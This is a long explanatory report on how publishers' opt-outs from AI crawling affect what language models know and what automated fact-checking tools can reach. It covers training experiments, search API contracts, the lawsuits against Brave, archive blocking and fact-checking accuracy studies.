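Fan and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in their data. One model learned from the full FineWeb-Edu corpus, and the other from a version without the sites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and trained on 100 billion tokens. For a third model, the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out.

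| Test (score from guessing) | Full corpus | Without opted-out sites | Also without listed news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU, exam questions (25) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| WinoGrande, choosing which of two words fits (50) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Questions about *New York Times* articles (25) | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

This experiment had the cleanest design and found no loss of general ability, but its models were weak. The full-corpus model did little better than guessing on several tests, and when a model has learned few facts, leaving out sources can't reduce its knowledge much. The five-point gain on WinoGrande from removing data is probably due to chance, which suggests how much single scores can vary.

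On a separate set of factual tests, the model trained without opted-out sites did noticeably worse in two categories: handling facts from tables and lists, and spotting claims altered to mislead. The researchers suggest that scientific and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help models resist false claims.

Removing the extra news sites did not lower scores on changing facts or political claims, and Fan's team concluded that newspaper articles "may not be as important as expected". That is fair for well-known facts, but the questions about changing facts came from Wikipedia edits, and the political ones came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Facts on Wikipedia or PolitiFact have usually appeared in several places, so neither test would include a hospital's debt that only one local paper reported.

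The team also tried adding back some of the missing text late in training. They trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites, then on a final 100 billion tokens that either included or left out nine medical sites, such as WebMD and Healthline. With the medical sites, the model's score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on health and science claims. In a much shorter training run, the same addition barely changed either score.

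Adding ten news sites had no consistent effect on tests of news knowledge. The medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only about 1 billion, so medicine may have stood out partly because there was more medical text. Medicine is still the best-supported case of opt-outs reducing what models know about a specialist field, although the gain from adding the medical sites was small.

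To test facts closer to the hospital example, the researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles with the help of an AI model. Leaving out the opted-out sites lowered the score by 1.4 percentage points, or 14 questions, which could easily be chance. Training for longer on the restricted corpus raised the score to 30.2%, above that of the model trained briefly on everything.

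None of this tests knowledge of recent events well. Fan's team applied the refusals of January 2025 to pages from every year, whereas a developer with old crawls would lose mainly new articles. Models predict text less well when it was written after their training data ends. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this in bits per byte, a standard prediction score where lower is better. Llama 3.1 8B, whose data ends in 2023, scored 0.855 on earlier text and 1.214 on later text. A model missing recent news might show a milder version of the same weakness.

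### What models know of pirated books

Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4o without a particular source, so *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) uses a natural experiment. It relies on Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books assembled for training language models. Jia and Nagaraj took up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. They blanked out one name in each passage and asked the model to supply it.

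Popular books are more likely both to be in Books3 and to appear elsewhere online, so simply comparing models' scores on books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication as what economists call an instrumental variable. Books3 contains many books from 2011 to 2018 and few from after 2020, apparently because of when the pirate library behind it was most active. If the year affects a model's score on a book only by changing whether the book is in Books3, they can use it to estimate the effect of inclusion.

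| Model | Average score | Estimated gain from Books3, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 |
| Llama 70B | 15% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 16% | 1.1 |
| Claude | 14% | 1.0 |
| Llama 8B | 4% | None detectable |

The gains were larger for books with few reviews on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. This fits the idea that leaving out a source matters less when other texts repeat what it contains. A model can learn the names in a bestseller from reviews and summaries, but for a little-read novel it may need the book itself. For the most popular books, the estimated effect was negative, which the researchers call puzzling.

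Jia and Nagaraj's method assumes that a book's publication year affects what models know about it only through whether the book is in Books3. That is debatable, because books from the 2010s may also be more common in other pirate libraries and more widely discussed online. The study controls for popularity using Goodreads reviews and ratings, but not for other pirated copies. Its estimates may therefore reflect access to pirated ebooks in general, and they do not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic used Books3.

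In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Matthew Sag, the law professor who filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation, objects to the claim that Jia and Nagaraj's study measures "performance". He argues that filling in a blanked-out name tests memorisation and shows "almost nothing" about whether a model is good at summarising, reasoning or following instructions. He is right about general ability, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves describe the test as narrow. But memory matters when somebody asks a model what a particular hospital owes. The study is good evidence that access to a rarely copied text affects what a large model remembers, though recalling a name in a passage is not quite the same as knowing a fact.

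### Do results from small models carry over?

Models probably don't know fewer particular facts when restricted sources are left out, although Books3 had a measurable effect on Llama 70B and no detectable effect on Llama 8B. Fan's team also warns that models as small as theirs may lack the capacity to memorise much. When the researchers put their *New York Times* questions to GPT-4o without showing it the articles, it answered 89.8% correctly, compared with 28.9% for their own model trained on the full corpus.

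GPT-4o may have learned those answers from the *Times*, from other sites or from copies, and it may have ruled out some wrong options by reasoning. Either way, it has far more knowledge of this kind to lose than a small model does. So if a small model gets no worse at such questions without restricted sources, that is little evidence of how a large one would do.

The result for general ability is more likely to carry over, because a model can learn grammar, arithmetic or programming from many different texts. It still may not hold for the largest developers, who already use much of the good text available and so may find it harder to replace what they lose. The experiment also used the refusals in place in January 2025, and more publishers have refused since. Nobody has yet published a comparison like Fan's using a model as large as those leading companies sell.

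### Norwegian books and newspapers

There is so much English text that a model trained without some large sites can still learn from similar material elsewhere. Norway's government wanted to know how much its publishers' work was worth to AI developers so it could design a compensation scheme. The National Library, which has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the country's newspapers, studied the question with two universities. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters.

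The base corpus held 40 billion words from web crawls, Wikipedia, government reports and other sources. The extended corpus held 82 billion, including about 26 billion from publishers' books and newspapers. Models were trained from scratch on each corpus for the same number of steps. Across 28 tasks, from translation to questions about the world, the model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.7% better on average.

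The team then took the base model and trained it further on different kinds of publishers' text.

| Text added to the base model | Words (billions) | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.2% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.4% |

Some of these gains may come from the extra training rather than the text. Every version received the same number of extra steps, so the differences between the rows are more informative. Newspapers produced twice the gain of nonfiction books, even though they supplied less text. Fiction lowered the average but made the model's writing more varied, which did not raise its scores on the other tests.

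Newspapers therefore look much more valuable in Norwegian than they did in Fan's English experiment. One explanation is that Norwegian, as a small language, has fewer substitutes for them, but the designs also differ. Fan's team removed about 4% of its corpus by taking out the extra news sites, while the Norwegian team roughly doubled its corpus by adding books and newspapers, along with more foreign text to keep the balance of languages. The Norwegian base model went through its smaller corpus about three times and the extended model went through its larger one about twice, so the extended model saw more varied text.

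The comparison measures what a large, well-edited collection adds to a web crawl. It does not separate copyrighted from uncopyrighted text, because many of the web pages in the base corpus were under copyright.

The advantage shrank to very little when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English. Either the amount of earlier training mattered more than the publishers' text, or Mistral had already trained on similar material. The team could not tell which, because Mistral's developer has not disclosed the model's training data. Training on nearly 5,000 written instructions and answers also narrowed the gap.

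After seeing the results, some rightsholders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, even as part of the base corpus. The team removed about a billion words and trained replacements, which performed about as well. Losing one group of newspapers therefore did little harm on these tests, even in Norwegian.

### Building models from permitted text

Some projects avoid the legal problem by collecting only text that anyone may use, change and share. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of such text, all of it in the public domain or openly licensed. The collection excludes text whose licence bans commercial use and text written by other AI models. Its 30 sources include research papers, computer code, patents, court opinions, old books, British parliamentary debates and Wikipedia.

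The team trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on the Common Pile and on several other collections, using 28 billion tokens each time. FineWeb produced the best model on most tests. The Common Pile model scored highest on exam questions and school science, but it did clearly worse than models trained on unlicensed collections on everyday common sense, such as how to do a household task. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because the Common Pile contains too few personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport.

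They also trained two larger models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The first used 1 trillion tokens and beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, especially in programming. The second used 2 trillion, but the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

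Comma shows that a developer can build a useful small model from openly licensed text. It does not isolate the effect of leaving out other text, because the Common Pile differs from a web crawl in subject, style and age as well as in its licences. Comparing Comma with Qwen3 does not isolate that effect either, because the two models differ enormously in the amount of training as well as in their data.

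Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions, is less strict and uses ordinary web pages unless their owners have opted out. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project checked the robots.txt files of the largest sites in January 2025 and deleted blocked pages from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The project kept a site's pages if it could not find a robots.txt file.

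The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. It is much closer to a commercial model than Fan's is, but the project compared it with other developers' models instead of a version trained on unfiltered data.

| Model, before later training | MMLU exam questions | Regional knowledge in 44 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 65.2% | 57.0% |
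| OLMo 2 32B | 71.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.3% | 69.7% |

Apertus trails Llama and Qwen on both tests, but it is unclear how much of the gap comes from opt-outs. About 40% of its training text was not in English, which may explain why it beat OLMo 2 on regional knowledge and lost to it on MMLU. Its training method also skipped some tokens to keep the model from reciting long passages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that their 70-billion-parameter model improved on the 8-billion one by less than usual. Missing sources could be one reason, but so could the share of non-English text or the training method.

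The best evidence about Apertus's filter is still Fan's experiment, which came from the same group of researchers. Other developers are adopting similar filters. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes one that the Italian company Engineering used to reduce copyrighted material in its training data, partly to comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Levendowski's argument about biased data

In her 2018 article *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, the law professor Amanda Levendowski argued that the risk of copyright lawsuits can make AI more biased. Developers need a huge number of works and may owe large damages if they copy them without permission. This gives them a reason to choose data that is easy to get and unlikely to bring a lawsuit, even if it represents people badly. Levendowski called such material "biased, low-friction data".

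One of Levendowski's examples is the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A federal regulator published them, and researchers have used them ever since, although they show only how one company's employees wrote to each other. Another example is books old enough to be out of copyright, which carry the prejudices of their time and leave out many people who had little chance to publish. She proposed relying on fair use, which would let developers train on a wider range of works.

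The Common Pile supports the first part of her argument. Its makers could legally use patents dating back to 1782 and American books from before 1929, but few modern blogs. As a result, the models trained on it were good at exams but poor at everyday common sense.

Her prediction about what developers would choose has held up less well. The largest companies copied most of the web and defended the copying in court. The projects that limit themselves to permitted text are mostly academic or publicly funded. Opt-outs could still produce a similar bias, even if every court accepted the fair use defence, because reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do.

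There is little evidence about whether either route makes a model's answers more prejudiced or partisan. Kandpal's team tested knowledge, reasoning and code. Fan's team asked whether political claims were true, which is not a test of political leaning. The Norwegian study included questions about racial, religious and gender bias, but combined them with truthfulness in one ranking. The model with publishers' text ranked higher when the models were trained from scratch, but lower when they started from Mistral. The written summary of the results contradicts the Mistral ranking.

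Models trained only on old text would be an extreme test of Levendowski's argument. *A Language Model from 1913* lists several whose training data ends between 1875 and 1930. Its scores for predicting earlier and later text show how changes in language and events affect the models' predictions, but they do not measure prejudice. Researchers could ask these models and modern ones the same social questions, although differences in their answers would reflect a century of changing attitudes as well as the effects of copyright.

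Opt-outs could also change a model's slant without removing any facts, and a test of factual knowledge would miss that change. When Fan's team left out the opted-out sites, the share of news articles in the corpus fell and the share of personal blogs rose. If a blogger retells the hospital story, the model may still learn that the hospital owes $40 million, but along with the blogger's account of who is to blame.

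Later training may hide or reverse a slant from the corpus. Apertus's developers, for example, gave it a separate round of training on controversial topics. A difference between two finished chatbots could therefore come from their developers' instructions rather than from the websites that refused their crawlers.

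## Which sources can a checking tool reach?

A gap in a model's training does less harm if somebody checks the model's answers. Suppose a chatbot tells a reader that the hospital owes $4 million, when the newspaper reported $40 million. An automated checking tool might catch the mistake in seconds, but it has to search an index that usually belongs to another company and then open the newspaper's own page.

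### One claim, five steps

The table follows the claim through a typical tool.

| Step | What the tool does | Legal or contractual obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form a query | Turns the claim into a search, such as the hospital's name plus "debt" | Few, unless the claim contains personal data |
| 2. Search | Sends the query to a search API | The provider may refuse the customer or close the service, and the publisher may have left the index |
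| 3. Open pages | Fetches the newspaper's article | Robots.txt, a bot test, a paywall or the site's terms |
| 4. Read the evidence | Gives the relevant passages to a model, which compares them with the claim | Copyright in the full text, and contract limits on storing search results |
| 5. Give a verdict | Publishes "contradicted", with a quotation and a link | Contract limits on quoting search results |

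A failure at the search step is harder to notice than a failure to open a page. If the newspaper's server blocks the tool, the tool can at least record that it found an article it couldn't read. If the article is missing from the index, the tool has no sign that it exists. It may report that it found no evidence, or it may find a blog that repeats the $4 million figure and mark the claim as supported.

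Some search APIs return long extracts from each page, so the tool can skip the third step. It then relies on the provider's copy, which may be older than the newspaper's latest correction.

### Renting an index

Few organisations can afford to crawl billions of pages and keep the copies up to date, so most checking tools rent access to another company's search index. The main English-language indexes belong to Google, Microsoft and the browser company Brave. Brave says its index has more than 40 billion pages, nearly twenty times as many as Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl. There are smaller indexes, such as that of the British search engine Mojeek, and Perplexity began selling access to its own index in September 2025.

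Renting access to a search engine's results became harder in 2025. According to PPC Land (2025), Microsoft gave customers three months' notice on 12 May that it would close the Bing Search APIs, which many developers had used to get plain lists of results. It closed them on 11 August. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) mentions reports that large customers such as the search engine DuckDuckGo would keep their access.

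Microsoft pointed everyone else to Grounding with Bing Search, a service for AI agents. Grounding means giving a model retrieved text to base its answer on. Under Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search*, customers get Bing's output after a language model has processed and summarised it. This is a poor fit for fact-checking because a checking tool needs the newspaper's own sentence, and the summary could introduce an error. The replacement also cost 40% to 483% more, according to PPC Land's headline.

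Google is closing its equivalent, the Custom Search JSON API. According to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, existing customers have until 1 January 2027 to move. The simplest replacements search at most 50 chosen sites. That might be enough for a tool that checks medical claims against official health pages, but a tool with this limit would miss the hospital story unless the local newspaper was already on its list. Customers who want to search the whole web have to fill in a form. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that this service has no public price, whereas earlier paid access cost about $5 per 1,000 requests.

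In June 2026 Microsoft announced Web IQ, a search service for AI agents built on Bing's index. It returns passages and links, which suit a checking tool better than a summary would. At launch developers could only register interest, according to Neowin's *Microsoft introduces Web IQ, a Bing-powered search system built for AI agents*.

Brave still lets anyone sign up online. Brave's *Alternatives to the Google Search API*, a sales page, lists its price as $5 per 1,000 searches and the price of Google's grounding service for its Gemini 3 models as $14. If a chatbot's answer contains 30 claims and the tool runs two searches for each, checking 10,000 such answers takes 600,000 searches, which would cost $3,000 from Brave or $8,400 at Google's rate. A newsroom could afford either for an occasional project, but a volunteer group probably couldn't afford to check answers continuously.

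Besides the problem of price, having so few indexes means that a checking tool and a chatbot may search the same one. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* claims that the company's system already powers most of the world's major AI assistants, including ChatGPT. If a checking tool also searches Bing's index, it may miss the same article that the chatbot missed, so its agreement with the chatbot is weak evidence that the answer is right. Searching two independent indexes would help, but would cost roughly twice as much.

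### What the contracts forbid

Before using Web IQ, a customer must describe its project, and Microsoft may turn it down. Customers may store or archive results only where the terms expressly allow it. Brave's *Search API Terms of Use*, last updated in February 2026, permit only the brief storage needed to run the customer's software. Fact-checkers normally keep their evidence in case somebody disputes a verdict. Under these contracts, a tool can keep a copy of an article it opened directly, subject to copyright, but not the search results that would show why it chose a blog over the newspaper.

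Both contracts also restrict evaluation. Brave's customers may not use search results to "evaluate" or "benchmark" AI models or services, including other companies'. Checking whether a chatbot's answer is true looks a lot like evaluating it. A fact-checker could argue that the clause is aimed at people who build AI products, because it ends with the words "or otherwise improve". That reading works well for a single verdict about the hospital but less well for a published ranking of chatbots by accuracy. Microsoft's clause is harder to read narrowly, because it separately forbids using the content to evaluate services that third parties might offer.

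Web IQ customers must also report to Microsoft, within 15 minutes, which results their software used and which ones users clicked, unless Microsoft waives this requirement. A group using Web IQ to test Microsoft's own Copilot would therefore give the company a running record of the group's sources.

The contracts leave customers with much of the legal risk of retrieval described earlier. If a law entitles news publishers to payment for the use of search results, Web IQ's customer has to pay it and defend Microsoft against any claim. Brave promises to cover some of its customers' infringement losses, but the promise excludes the search results themselves. Large companies may be able to negotiate better terms, but a charity that signs up online has to accept the standard ones.

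### The newspapers' suits against Brave

The legal status of Brave's index is in dispute. On 2 November 2026 *The New York Times* sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan, and the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Orlando Sentinel* and New York's *Daily News* together brought a similar case the same day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave over AI scraping* that both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as buyers of Brave's search data. The five companies are not defendants in either case.

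The three newspapers accuse Brave of directly infringing copyright, of being liable for infringement by others, and of bypassing access controls in breach of Section 1201. They allege that Brave has made more than $100 million by copying and reselling publishers' work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026). They also object to a browser setting that Brave advertises as a way to get past paywalls. Their claim for unjust enrichment under New York law may be dismissed, since Judges Stein and Engelmayer of the same court have dismissed such claims in the OpenAI and Reddit cases.

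The publishers object to the resale as well as the copying. The News Media Alliance's *Wholesaling of Search Indexes* (2025) points out that the data Google sells for grounding may include text that Google copied for indexing but never displayed in its search results. Publishers let search engines index them in return for readers, but an AI company that buys the extract from Brave gets the hospital's debt figure without sending the newspaper any readers. *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that the publishers also fear losing licensing income, because a company that can buy their reporting from Brave has less reason to buy it from them.

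Brave had not responded publicly to the November suits when reporters asked, but it had stated its position in an earlier dispute. In March 2025 it sued News Corp, which had threatened to sue it. Reuters' *News Corp sued by Brave Software, a Google search engine rival* (2025) quotes Brave's argument that indexing websites is fair use and something "which all search engine operators must do to exist". News Corp filed its own suit in July 2026.

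That argument is strongest for a list of links with short snippets and weaker for the product most useful to a checking tool, which returns long passages so that the customer need not open the page. Brave's marketing may also weaken the argument. Stanciuc quotes Brave's description of its API as commonly used for "training and grounding" large language models, although the standard terms forbid training. Brave may have given its largest customers different terms.

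In both lawsuits, the plaintiffs also complain that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, which leaves publishers unable to refuse it in robots.txt. *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement* (Tani, 2026) reports a similar allegation by News Corp. Brave explains on its help pages that many sites admit Google and turn away lesser-known search engines, so it gives its crawler no distinct name and instead skips any page that Googlebot may not visit. All 70 large publishers that FT Strategies examined give Googlebot at least some access. Brave can therefore index sites that would probably refuse it if they could, which benefits small checking tools that rent its index. The publishers' complaint is reasonable, but if every new search engine had to ask each site for permission, Google's lead would be very hard to reduce.

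No court had ruled on the newspapers' claims by early December. If the newspapers win, Brave might remove their articles, shorten its extracts, pay for licences or stop selling search data. Any of these would hurt independent checkers more in 2027 than it would have in 2024, when developers could still switch to Bing or Google.

### Opening the page

After the search finds the hospital article, the tool usually has to open it. The large chatbots do this with user-triggered fetchers, and their operators disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these fetchers.

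| Company | Fetcher | Stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Google | Google-Agent and others | Fetchers "generally ignore" the rules |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores them |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows them |

OpenAI and Google give the same reason: a person asked for the page. A browser does not check robots.txt before showing someone an article, and on this view the fetcher acts as the reader's browser. Publishers can answer that a browser shows the reader the whole page, including advertising and subscription offers, whereas a chatbot may pass on only the figure the reader wanted. According to Search Engine Journal, TollBit, a company that helps sites charge for bot access, counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator calls it.

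Site owners refuse these fetchers less often than they refuse training bots. The first two rows below come from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who examined the million most visited sites in 2025, and the third comes from Mehri and colleagues' October 2026 survey of startups.

| Sites | Block the training bot | Block the user-triggered fetcher |
|---|---|---|
| Top million, OpenAI's bots | 10.6% | 6.5% |
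| Top million, Anthropic's bots | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| 569 startups, any company's bots | 3.2% | 0.9% |

News outlets of every political leaning and accuracy rating also blocked GPTBot more often than ChatGPT-User. Some owners may have decided to allow visits on a reader's behalf but not training. Others may have copied a list of bots that left out the newer names. For Anthropic's row, the researchers counted refusals of an older name, Claude-Web, and a site that lists only that name may not have refused today's Claude-User.

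If the newspaper disallows both ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, Claude won't open the article but ChatGPT still may. The company that respects the newspaper's wishes therefore has the less informed product. A bot-blocking service can block both from opening it.

An independent checking tool has to choose a policy for its own fetcher. It can use OpenAI's reasoning when a reader has asked about one claim, but that reasoning is less convincing when the tool checks thousands of stored answers overnight. Judging by robots.txt alone, most of the web would be open to an unknown, well-behaved bot. Only 4.0% of the top million sites block even Googlebot from the whole site, and nearly two-thirds of the robots.txt files have a single set of rules for all bots. But publishers such as *The Wall Street Journal* refuse every bot they have not approved, and theirs are often the sites a fact-checker most wants.

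The tool could instead open the page through its search provider. Web IQ has a function for this, but customers may use it only for pages that are open to the general public, so a fact-checker can't use it to fetch an article they have paid for. In its announcement of Web IQ, Microsoft also promises publishers that it will honour robots.txt and their other access preferences.

### When the page has changed

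Even an open page may have changed since the chatbot read it. Suppose the newspaper first printed $4 million by mistake and corrected it to $40 million at noon without a note. A chatbot that read the article at nine would repeat the error. A tool that opened the page at three would find $40 million and conclude that the chatbot had made up its answer. An archived copy from that morning would show that the mistake was the newspaper's.

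The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is the usual place to look for such a copy, but a growing number of publishers block it. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites in nine countries that disallowed at least one of the Archive's bots. USA Today Co owned 87% of them. *The New York Times* blocks the Archive's crawler outright. *The Guardian* limited access to its article pages but left its home pages and topic pages available. Reddit has allowed the Archive to save only its home page since August 2025.

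The publishers fear that AI companies will use the Internet Archive to get around their barriers, because its copies are in an orderly format and have no paywall. *The Guardian* was especially worried about the Archive's APIs, which let software request saved pages in bulk. The fear has some basis, since Google's C4 corpus contained pages from the Wayback Machine. But *The Guardian* had not documented any AI company taking its articles this way and described its restrictions as a precaution. The Archive replies that it limits bulk downloading and that publishers are sacrificing the historical record to solve a problem it already manages.

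The loss to fact-checkers grows with time. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. If the newspaper closes and nobody has saved the hospital article, a checker can't tell a genuine old report from an invented one. The loss is also permanent, because an archive that gets permission in 2028 can't save a page as it was in 2026.

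Other copies exist, but each has drawbacks. A fact-checker can save a page while working on it, which helps only if somebody already doubts the claim. Archive.today, an anonymous service that stores many paywalled articles, lost much of its credibility in February 2026. Wikipedia's English-language editors decided that month to remove links to it after finding that its operators had altered saved pages. National libraries offer more reliable copies, and British law lets the British Library and five others collect British websites without asking the owners. But checking tools can't use these copies, because readers generally have to view them on the libraries' premises and each library may show an item on only one screen at a time.

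### What a person can do

A human fact-checker can get around most of these barriers without a search API or a policy on robots.txt. They can subscribe to the newspaper, read the article through a public library's news database, or look at a printed copy. They can also call the hospital and ask for its audited accounts, which are better evidence than any article about them.

A fact-checker's subscription to a newspaper does not necessarily allow a checking tool to read it. The newspaper's terms may let one person read and forbid automated access, and library databases often have similar conditions. The newspaper would have a stronger contract claim against the fact-checker than against an anonymous crawler, because the fact-checker has agreed to those terms.

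People are slow, however. If each claim takes 20 minutes, checking an answer with 30 claims takes ten hours. It makes sense for the tool to settle the claims it can from open pages and pass the rest to a person, with a list of the articles it found but couldn't open. This doesn't help with claims for which the index returned nothing, because the person would have no leads either and would have to think of another source, such as phoning the hospital.

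### Opening up the indexes

Governments have begun to treat search data as something competitors need. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he ordered the company to share certain data with "qualified competitors" and to sell them search results for up to five years. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend the data-sharing during the appeal.

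The order would help fact-checkers only indirectly. A qualified competitor has to show that it plans to compete in general search, and a charity that runs a checking tool has no such plan. The index data is mainly web addresses and details such as when Google last crawled each one, and Google has to supply it only once. A new search engine could use it to find out that the hospital article exists, but would still have to fetch the text from the newspaper, which might allow Googlebot and block all other crawlers. If the order leads to another company selling search results, checking tools could gain a supplier.

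In Europe, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, requires Google to give other search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Google must first anonymise personal data, which it has done partly by leaving out rare queries. This protects people who search for their own name and illness, but it also removes searches such as a question about one local hospital's debt, which are the most useful for finding obscure pages. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should comply, including how it should anonymise the data and whether chatbot providers qualify to receive it. The duty doesn't cover Google's index of pages, so a rival still has to build its own.

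The Open Web Index offers the index itself as a public resource. A group of 14 European universities, computing centres and other organisations began building it in 2022 with €8.5 million from the EU, and opened a pilot version in June 2025. Users download parts of the index and run their own search services on them. A fact-checking group could therefore keep a fixed copy of its evidence and let others repeat its searches, which the commercial contracts restrict.

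But the group would need engineers and servers to replace the searches Brave sells for half a cent each. The public index is also much smaller than Google's and has no comparable record of clicks for ranking pages, so it is more likely to miss a local story. The €8.5 million would not pay for a commercial search engine's crawling for long. Because the project's crawler obeys robots.txt, a newspaper that refuses unfamiliar bots will be missing from the public index too.

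## Does restricted access make fact-checking worse?

The argument that restricted access makes fact-checking worse starts with the claim that reliable sites block bots more often than unreliable sites do. Fact-checking tools reach the web through bots and search indexes, so they would have a worse selection of pages to work from. They would then give worse verdicts and miss more of a chatbot's mistakes.

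The evidence for the first step is good. For example, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites are far more likely than misinformation sites to bar AI bots. The second step is doubtful for widely covered subjects, because search engines can usually find another good page. Experiments support part of the third step, but they also show that checkers make many mistakes even when given the right evidence. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of crawler blocking on automated fact-checking.

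### Do checkers end up with worse pages?

A training corpus takes in pages in bulk, so its quality depends on how many good sites stay open. A fact-checker opens perhaps ten pages per claim, chosen by a search engine. If half the good sites on a subject block bots, the search engine can still fill the top ten from the other half. The selection gets much worse only if the subject had few good pages to begin with.

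*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) examined about 28,700 sources that GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat cited, and rated most of them highly credible. About 130 were disinformation sources on Russia's war in Ukraine, and roughly three-quarters of those had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. The BBC's refusal of AI crawlers did not push ChatGPT towards conspiracy sites in IPPR's test, where the chatbot relied most on *The Guardian*.

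These studies began after many publishers had already refused AI bots, so they cannot show what the chatbots would have cited on a fully open web. They also provide little evidence about claims with only one good source, such as the claim about the hospital's debt.

### Checking with less evidence

The closest experiment comes from Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* They built a fact-checker on a small open model with 9 billion parameters and tested it on 293 claims from three public test sets. Two of the sets, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, contain claims to check against Wikipedia. The third, AVeriTeC, contains real claims that fact-checking organisations have investigated.

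The checker went through the claims twice. It first searched a tiny store that held only the evidence human annotators had used. It then searched all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, a large collection of archived web pages for each claim.

| Test set | Accuracy with the annotators' evidence | Accuracy with the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (100 claims) | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 (93 claims) | 74% | 57% |
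| AVeriTeC (100 claims) | 65% | 36% |

Of the tests, AVeriTeC is the most like a web with missing pages. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the claims. The archive held every cited page for only 39 of those claims, and at least one cited page for 66. After searching and selecting, the checker had text from all the cited pages for six claims.

But the two runs also used different kinds of evidence. In the first, the checker read the annotators' short answers, some of which stated the conclusion outright, and in the second it read raw text from web pages. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the 29-point fall came from missing pages. Both scores are also poor, since a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%.

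In the Wikipedia tests, the full collection contained all the evidence but made it harder to find. Of the 128 claims that Wikipedia could settle, the checker got 101 right whether it searched about 50 passages or 20.8 million.

Nearly all the loss came from 65 claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough information". The checker gave 49 of them that label when it used the tiny stores, which often held nothing on the subject, but only 14 when it used all of Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, it declared 48 of the claims true or false, because it found pages on the right subject and treated them as proof. Some of those verdicts may be correct, because Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators missed.

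A blocked article could cause the same mistake. Suppose the checker cannot read the newspaper's story but finds the hospital's website, a report on its new wing and a blog about its finances. It has plenty of text about the hospital but nothing that confirms or refutes the claim about its debt, and a small model may well give a verdict anyway.

Models are more cautious when they have nothing relevant to read. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), by the same team of Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, tested systems on 300 AVeriTeC claims after removing the annotators' evidence and leaving only passages written for other claims. The systems gave a definite verdict on only 7% to 14% of the claims. Between 63% and 81% of those verdicts matched the annotators' label, perhaps because the models remembered the story or guessed well. The two experiments differ in too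 many ways for a precise comparison, but they suggest that losing the one page that matters can be more dangerous than losing every page on a subject.

More searching did not clearly help. When the checker could plan its own searches, it scored 42% on the AVeriTeC archive instead of 36%, but it made about ten times as many calls to the model, and the gain could be due to chance. Rerunning the original system on the full collections changed 32 of the 293 verdicts.

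The checker also made many errors that better access would not fix. In the first run, it gave the wrong verdict on 56 claims even though it had all the annotators' evidence. One claim was that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicted this and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic safeguard detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

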